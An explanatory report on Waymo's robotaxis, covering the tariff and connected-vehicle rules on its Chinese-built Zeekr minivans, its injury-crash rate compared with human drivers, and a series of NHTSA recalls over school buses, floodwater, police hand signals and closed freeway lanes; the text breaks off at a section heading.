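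The two accounts do not contradict each other, since "less than half" could mean a sixth, but the saving could be anything from a few thousand dollars to $75,000 or more. 凤凰网's claim that an Ojai costs less than half as much as an I-Pace is overstated, because even the lowest total at the correct rate, $106,450, is 53% of Morgan Stanley's $200,000.

The Jaguar comparison matters less for Waymo's next decision, because Waymo can no longer buy new I-Paces. It can still choose how many more Ojais to buy and how many American-built cars to buy instead.

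### The connected vehicle rule

Tariffs raise the price of Chinese cars, but the connected vehicle rule can keep them off the market altogether. The Commerce Department finalised the rule in January 2025, under President Biden. The department was concerned that whoever controls a modern car's software could collect the data it records about its location and surroundings, or interfere with the car remotely.

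The rule covers two kinds of technology. One is the connectivity system, meaning the hardware and software that let a car communicate by radio with the outside world, for example through a mobile network, Wi-Fi or a satellite. The other is automated driving software, which can perform the whole task of driving. Some press summaries include driver assistance, but the rule starts at Level 3. Its bans apply to technology from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, and they start at different times:

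| What the rule bans | From |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling connected cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity software or automated driving software | model year 2027 |
| Sales of connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, even if they build the cars in the US | model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | model year 2030, or January 1, 2029, for parts without a model year |

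Carmakers often start selling a model year during the previous calendar year, so the software ban was already relevant to vehicles that arrived in 2026.

Waymo says the imported Ojai contains none of the banned technology. The vehicle cannot communicate or drive itself when it arrives in Los Angeles. Waymo adds both abilities in Arizona with its own system. By Waymo's account, Zeekr sells it a plain electric minivan, and Waymo, an American company, turns it into a connected car.

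That argument fits the rule well, because the bans depend on who supplied particular technology, not on where the body was built. It also explains why Waymo imports incomplete cars even though it still pays the full tariff rate. But the argument depends on Zeekr's equipment being completely separate from Waymo's. If Zeekr left a working modem in the car, or its engineers supplied the software for the mobile connection, Waymo would lose its main defence.

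Removing the connectivity still leaves some Chinese software in the car. An electric car needs electronic controllers for its battery, motor and brakes, and a vehicle that arrives with a working drivetrain presumably has Zeekr's. The rule does not cover controllers without a radio link. But Waymo's computer has a radio link and must send commands to the rest of the car, so an attacker who knew of a weakness in a controller might try to reach it through that computer. Waymo can restrict which messages pass between the two, but outsiders cannot check how well it does so. Compliance with the rule is therefore weaker evidence of security than an independent inspection would be.

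#### The supposed exemption for older contracts

The rule's start dates depend on the car's model year or, for some parts, the import date, not on when a contract was signed. Some press reports wrongly explain the imports' legality by the contract date. 凤凰网 wrote in August that the rule exempts contracts signed before 2030, and that Waymo's agreement with Geely qualifies because it dates from 2021. The mistake probably comes from the hardware ban, which exempts cars from model years before 2030.

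Waymo would have to comply with the software ban from model year 2027, whatever it agreed with Geely in 2021. With a general exemption for contracts, it could have imported finished Zeekrs with Chinese connectivity for years.

Customs officials waived the new 25% tariff on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes if the buyer had signed the contract before May 14, 2024. Electric cars got no such exemption for older contracts, so the early date of Waymo's agreement doesn't reduce its tariff.

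### Objections in Washington

The Next Web reported in May that a US senator had publicly questioned Waymo's use of Chinese-built vehicles. Waymo responds to such criticism as Karp does, by saying that China supplies a bare vehicle and Waymo adds an American-built driving system in the United States. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a Chinese company could watch passengers or take control of the car, although the doubts about the remaining controllers still apply.

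Importing the minivan without a modem does less to answer the industrial objection. The US Trade Representative raised the duty on electric cars partly to encourage companies to buy outside China and invest in American production. Waymo instead imported most of its Ojais after the rate went up. The 2025 proclamation treats car imports as a security problem in themselves because they weaken the country's industrial base, and on that view the missing modem makes little difference. The fitting work creates jobs in Mesa, but Zeekr still builds the body and battery in Ningbo.

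Waymo can fairly reply that it is acting legally and paying the tariff. Santana (2026) points out in *Waymo imported 3,200 Chinese-built Zeekr EVs through the Port of LA* that Chinese electric cars are legal to sell in the United States but cost too much to import. Most private buyers would not pay more than double for a car. Waymo can spread the extra cost over thousands of rides, so a tariff that keeps Chinese brands out of showrooms has much less effect on a robotaxi company.

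For the same reason, a higher tariff might not satisfy critics who want the imports to stop. To stop them, Congress or the Commerce Department would have to extend the restrictions on connected technology to the vehicle itself. That is a greater risk to Waymo's supply than another few thousand dollars of duty, and one reason for Waymo to have a second vehicle.

### The American-built alternative

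Waymo's second vehicle is the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric SUV. Hyundai builds it at a factory in Georgia, and when the companies announced their partnership in October 2024, they said Waymo's cars would come from there. Import duty doesn't apply to a finished Ioniq 5 from Georgia, but it may apply to some of the parts, because the 2025 proclamation also covers imported car parts.

The timing is less favourable, because the Ioniq 5 was still in supervised tests in July 2026. If it follows the Ojai's path, with months of employee trips and then a wait for permission to charge fares in California, paid rides there would start in 2027 at the earliest.

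Waymo has not published what it pays Hyundai. With the same self-driving hardware in both vehicles, the Ioniq 5 would be cheaper if Hyundai charged less than the Ojai's landed cost of about $86,500. US list prices for the ordinary 2026 model start far below that, at about $35,000. Waymo's version costs more to build because it needs doors that can close by themselves and backup systems for functions such as braking and steering. If Waymo paid $50,000 for it, the $20,000 to $25,000 of hardware would bring the total to $70,000 to $75,000, about $36,000 less than an Ojai with the same hardware.

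On price, the case for the Ioniq 5 is strong unless the modifications are far more expensive than that. Without the tariff, the case would be weak, because an Ojai would cost about $12,000 less than this hypothetical Ioniq 5. The tariff is therefore giving Waymo the incentive that the US Trade Representative intended, although it works slowly because a robotaxi takes years to develop.

Passengers may still prefer the minivan. The Ioniq 5 is a conventional car with hinged doors and a driver's seat, while the Ojai's low, flat floor is easier for people with luggage or limited mobility. Waymo also has more than 3,000 Ojais in the country and has paid the duty on them, so it has no reason to leave them unused. It will probably run both vehicles for several years, and the mix will depend on how quickly Hyundai can deliver and how the US government treats further imports from Ningbo.

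The Ojai could have a longer future outside the United States. Newmobility.news considers it a natural candidate for Europe, though Waymo has not confirmed this and its test cars in London were Jaguars. Minivans shipped directly from Ningbo to Europe would avoid US duties but face European ones. Exporting the minivans now in Arizona would make less sense, because US customs does not refund the 25% car duty when a vehicle leaves the country.

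## How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The estimated rate for people driving in the same areas is 3.77, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower. The human rate relies heavily on estimates, and a deliberately harsh benchmark brings the reduction closer to half. Fatal crashes are still too few to compare with confidence.

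### From crash reports to a percentage

Waymo calculates its crash rates from the reports that companies must file on crashes involving automated driving, under a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. It selects the reports that reach a given level of severity. A crash counts as an injury crash if there is even one alleged minor injury, whether the person was in the robotaxi, in another vehicle or on foot, and whoever was at fault. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was properly parked, because police data on human drivers don't count such vehicles either. Its published figures imply about 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, which gives the rate of 0.67 per million miles.

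Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. They then give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, since dense districts generally have more crashes per mile.

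The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's crash rate is calculated the way a single driver's would be, so comparing it with crashes per mile driven by all cars would make a robotaxi with an ordinary record look twice as dangerous as it is.

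Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the benchmark. Waymo doesn't make the correction for crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries.

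Crashes are partly a matter of luck, so Waymo's 183 crashes are consistent with a long-run average of about 157 to 212 over the same distance. Human drivers would have had about 1,024, so the reduction is between 79% and 85%. Luck hardly affects the human figures, because people have driven billions of miles in these counties. But this range doesn't account for errors in the 32% or in the weighting of districts, and either could change the result more than luck does.

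### Results through June 2026

The same calculation works for other kinds of crash. The counts and intervals below follow from Waymo's published figures and may differ slightly from the intervals in its charts because of rounding:

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
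| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

Waymo had 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, and 0.29 airbag deployments per million miles, compared with 1.61. The airbag figure is useful because it doesn't depend on whether anyone complained of pain.

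The serious-injury reduction is the largest of the six, but it is based on only three crashes. Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were also serious-injury crashes, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

The count also includes injuries that Waymo's car did not cause. On July 26, 2026, a car hit and seriously injured a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo robotaxi, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo counts the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so if the police report confirms that the pedestrian was seriously hurt, the crash will appear in Waymo's next update as the first serious one in Los Angeles.

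The results by city differ mainly because the human benchmark does:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

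San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Leaving it out would lower the overall figure from 82% to about 73%. The cities that opened in 2026 don't have enough miles for a comparison of their own.

The estimates have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. The first peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the method to 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. By March 2026, with more than 220 million miles, that reduction had reached 94%, according to Quartz (2026).

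Insurance claims are a second source of evidence. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which other people make after a crash. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Claims are useful because they don't depend on anyone calling the police, but these studies cover less than a tenth of the miles now in Waymo's crash data.

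### Who hit whom

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts for human drivers, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. The difference is much smaller for rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88, compared with a benchmark of 169.

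Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In most of them, someone else drove into the robotaxi. Another vehicle hit it from behind in 48 crashes. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped robotaxi from a different direction, and in a further 12, someone ran into a moving one.

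Fault was mixed or unclear in four cases. In Santa Monica, a robotaxi hit a child near a school at drop-off time after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving robotaxi, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

In the last two crashes, nothing touched the robotaxi. The worse one happened in October 2025 on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A robotaxi that was not cleared for freeways had entered by mistake and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's method excludes such crashes for both robotaxis and human drivers, which slightly favors robotaxis if they stop in odd places more often than people do. But these are only two of 78 cases, so the effect on the injury rate must be small.

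Waymo supplies the narratives in these reports and has an interest in how they read. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured how much wording can matter by having a language model classify the crash narratives of all US operators and checking its answers against separate data on where the vehicles made contact. The contact data identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle did the striking, but the model recognised only seven of them from the narratives. The contact data still favour the robotaxis. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

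### Independent analyses

The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. Waymo raises the human crash count to allow for unreported crashes. The researchers instead lowered the robotaxi count by reading the incident narratives and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Across all operators, they judged that only 22% of 736 incidents would certainly or possibly have been reported, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo car.

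Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Its rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own result.

The estimates are less reliable for smaller subsets of the data. Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's later data provide much better evidence about cyclist crashes, with nine recorded against the benchmark's prediction of 65.

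Teoh and colleagues used mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and no federal rule requires operators to report it. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the current data collection system could not keep up with a large expansion.

Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, and crashes involving a single vehicle, made up much smaller shares of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the turning result depends more on the language model's classifications. Neither result can show how often robotaxis crash, but both are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in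 intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

Jang also found that tow-truck records are a poor measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and in 159 its crash partner did. This doesn't necessarily mean the robotaxis suffered more damage, because operators also tow a car when it can no longer drive itself, which can happen after a minor knock to a sensor.

### Deaths

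Waymo cars have been in at least three fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, describes one in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody aboard.

The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025. A Waymo car was slowing to turn into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing (2025) reported that the rider fell into the next lane, where another car ran them over and drove away.

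In Dallas in August 2026, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo car, according to statements by Waymo and the police reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). All three Waymo cars were empty, so no Waymo passengers were killed.

The national road death rate is a poor basis for comparison with Waymo's record. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts each death once however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's record includes every crash its cars were in. The US averages about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which works out to about three deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo cars were in at least two fatal crashes over that distance, a similar number, not counting the later crash in Dallas.

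Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. Away from freeways, human drivers in four of Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Two crashes instead of six would be a 67% reduction, but the 95% interval runs from a 96% reduction to a 21% increase. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6% of the time.

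A death rate far above the human one is therefore unlikely, but an equal rate is possible. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The drop in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, because many of the same mistakes cause both. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results are promising, but they depend on how realistically Waymo simulated the other people involved.

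### Objections to the comparison

#### Waymo's own data

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies behind its figures. Peer reviewers have checked the method, and anyone can download the list of crashes, match it to NHTSA's files and repeat the calculation. Outsiders can't check the mileage as easily, but Waymo would have had to overstate it more than fivefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human benchmark.

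#### The choice of benchmark

The human benchmark is a more serious problem, especially in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS study counts only reported crashes, across a whole urban area. Waymo's method better matches the conditions a robotaxi drives in, but the fivefold gap between the estimates means the comparison could still be far off.

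At the IIHS human rates, drivers covering the distance Waymo had driven in each of the four areas by June 2026 would have had about 373 injury crashes in total. Waymo had about 176, or 53% fewer. The true reduction is very probably larger, because this comparison counts every injury alleged after a robotaxi crash but only those human crashes that were reported to the police.

The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right benchmark for the effect of replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober Uber driver needs a different benchmark, and Waymo says the public data for it don't exist across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) partly addressed this in San Francisco, finding that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than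 human ride-hailing drivers and Cruise had more. The study covers an early period in Waymo's growth, so it is a weak guide to the size of the difference today.

#### Newer cars

Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car and have better safety equipment. To account for this, the second Swiss Re study compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Those results imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than the whole human fleet. Lowering Waymo's human benchmark by 20% would reduce the 82% difference to about 78%, so newer cars explain only a little of it.

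#### Easier roads and weather

Waymo's cars drive on mapped city streets, often with low speed limits. In the IIHS data, 48% of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Lower speeds make injuries less likely, and weighting by district may not fully account for that. Darkness may bias the comparison against Waymo, because 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage data are annual averages.

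None of the five areas gets much snow, so both the Waymo and human data include little snow driving. That makes the comparison fair for those places, but it doesn't show how the cars will do in a Denver winter. The comparison also excludes freeways, a pressing gap after California barred Waymo's driverless cars from them in November 2026.

#### Software that keeps changing

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that Waymo's cars and software change constantly (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua, 2026). Much of the record therefore describes older versions. The objection is sound in principle, but the recent results don't suggest that safety has declined. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at the end of 2025 and still 82% in June 2026, after another 100 million miles, so those miles must have been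 about as safe, relative to human drivers, as the earlier ones.

The objection has more force for the Ojai minivan, because the figures through June are overwhelmingly a record of the older Jaguars.

#### Empty miles

A robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash of some severity injures someone. This figure applies to injuries per crash, not crashes per mile.

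Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is a good answer, and arithmetic supports it. If the cars were empty for half of their 271 million miles, dividing all 183 injury crashes by only the occupied miles would double the rate to 1.35 per million miles, which is still 64% below the benchmark.

#### Injuries across a whole city

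Critics also point out that streets in Waymo's cities have not become safer. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. It called this a 2.6% increase, but by those counts it was 0.4%. It also noted that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023.

City crash totals are a weak test of a fleet this small. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo drove about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the IIHS study areas. The critics are right, though, that a lower crash rate doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. Waymo estimates that it has prevented 841 injury crashes, assuming that people would otherwise have driven the same distance. But some passengers would have walked or taken a bus, and a private car would not have driven the empty miles between rides.

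### California's separate count of collisions

Waymo's crash rate looks much worse in the CPUC's data. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, according to Hubbard. That is nine times Waymo's injury rate and well above the human benchmark of 3.77.

The CPUC counts any contact, however minor, while the benchmark covers only crashes that injured someone. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported to NHTSA changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions, so there is no human rate to compare with the 6.0.

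The CPUC figure is more useful for tracking Waymo over time. Waymo had 291 collisions in the second quarter, or about 10 per million miles, and the third-quarter rate was the lowest of the seven quarters published in this format. Part of the fall in collisions per mile is due to the rise in empty miles, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29%.

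## Where the cars have failed and how regulators responded

Waymo issued five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater, entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from cars entering closed lanes in autumn 2026, so neither affects its injury rate, which is far below that of human drivers.

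These failures also differ from ordinary crashes because Waymo's cars share their driving software. When a person ignores a school bus's stop sign, only one driver has made a mistake, but a fault in Waymo's software may cause any car in the fleet to make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo owns all the cars, so it can also correct the whole fleet without writing to owners or booking visits to dealers. In three of its six recalls since May 2025, every car already had the new software when Waymo reported the recall, so those recalls put the fault on the public record but led to no further repairs.

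### From inquiry to recall

An NHTSA investigation usually opens with a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency tries to establish what happened and how often. A news report or a crash report from the company can prompt one. NHTSA then sends the company an information request about similar incidents. If the company decides that its system has a safety defect, it files a recall report describing the fault and the remedy. If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Inside Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict the cars immediately, and a Safety Board decides whether to recall them.

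The process can take a year, as it did when Waymo's cars kept hitting gates and chains. NHTSA opened an evaluation on May 13, 2024, and ten days later asked about seven such collisions since December 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo disclosed nine more. It finished updating the fleet on December 26, 2024, but did not report the recall until May 2025. Nobody was injured in the collisions.

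The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates separately and more slowly, to find a probable cause and make recommendations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the board's final report on those incidents to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo has reported these recalls since May 2025:

| Reported | Fault | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
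| May 12, 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software, complete in December 2024 |
| December 10, 2025 | Moving off too early after stopping for a school bus | 3,067 | Software, complete on November 17, 2025 |
| May 6, 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; permanent fix still in development in May |
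| June 12, 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, complete on June 29 |
| November 19, 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No fix by November 30; cars kept off freeways |
| November 19, 2026 | Not staying stopped for manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software, in place before the report |

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) also mentions recalls over how the cars predicted a towed vehicle's movement and responded to poles.

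Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the two November recalls appear to cover every self-driving car Waymo has. The recall figure of 4,488 is therefore a firmer count of the fleet than the usual 4,000.

### Stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a news report of the incident (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

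Waymo traced the fault to an existing feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo sent out a correction between November 5 and 17. By then it had received 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

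Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that school officials documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing. The Austin school district told NHTSA that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In its letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district called the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

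Some of those five cars may not yet have had the correction, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. That delay can't explain a failure in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that morning, and it asked a remote agent in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

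The November update could not have prevented this, because it corrected the car's own reasoning about blocking the bus, and this time the car broke the same law for a different reason. The school district reported another case two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB also opened an investigation into an incident in Austin on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

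On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. That is a serious finding, but the update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix includes about nine months of school. If NHTSA had found 40 incidents before the fix and 60 after it, the monthly number would have fallen from 20 to fewer than seven.

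NHTSA has withheld the real number of incidents, as the website Bot Mutiny pointed out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to report the car and an authority to act, so incidents can go uncited.

Human drivers often break the same law. Austin's schools reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. Waymo has only a few hundred cars in the city, so the totals can't show whether its cars are better or worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed the update had made them better. Researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered to test that claim.

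### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, moved to the front of it, and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The robotaxi, coming the other way at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

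The NTSB relied on video from the school and the car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written within days of the collision, instead describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. In both accounts, a vehicle would have hidden her from the robotaxi until shortly before the collision.

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that the car had slowed to less than 6 miles an hour when it hit the child. Waymo said its peer-reviewed model indicated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so that collision would have had more than five times the energy. The Robot Report noted that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

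Even if Waymo is right about the braking, the car may have been going too fast beforehand. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard present. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 miles an hour, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone had ended 40 feet earlier. At 17 miles an hour, a car covers that distance in less than two seconds. The car's speed inside the slower zone therefore matters, and NHTSA said it expected to examine whether the system kept to posted limits.

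By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause of the collision, and none of Waymo's recalls concerned it. It is therefore not yet clear whether the car had a defect or whether a careful driver could also have hit the girl.

### Floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on instead of stopping.

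Waymo responded the same day with temporary limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 cars able to drive without a human. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on May 6. NHTSA told the company to describe that fix in an amended report.

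Cars drove into standing water despite the temporary limits, and later in May Waymo paused service in several cities, including San Antonio. The flooding may partly explain why San Antonio opened to everyone almost two months after Houston.

Suspending service keeps cars out of floods only if Waymo anticipates them, and it leaves passengers without rides in weather when many people would want one. A permanent fix would let the car distinguish a puddle from deep water and turn back when necessary. That is difficult because the car's sensors mainly detect the water's surface, while the danger depends on its depth.

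### Emergency vehicles and police directing traffic

Waymo's cars have obstructed emergency crews, most seriously during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, and have failed to follow police instructions. At an emergency scene, an officer can override a green light with a gesture, and patrol cars can close a road that the map shows as open.

One of the November 2026 recalls covers cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported it together with the freeway recall. Waymo had corrected the software by the time it filed the recall report, but it is too early to tell whether the fix will last.

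That same month, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars as a rolling roadblock to slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, Rivers reported. Another driver's video of the attempt spread widely online.

Waymo had already worked on a related problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in May, police pursued one of the company's cars as it sped through a freeway construction zone with a couple inside. The software update that followed in June improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The update may therefore not have covered a rolling roadblock on an open freeway.

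### Freeway construction zones

In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, Fox News reported. Freeways have few pedestrians and no junctions with traffic lights, but construction crews can close lanes overnight.

#### The spring halt and the return

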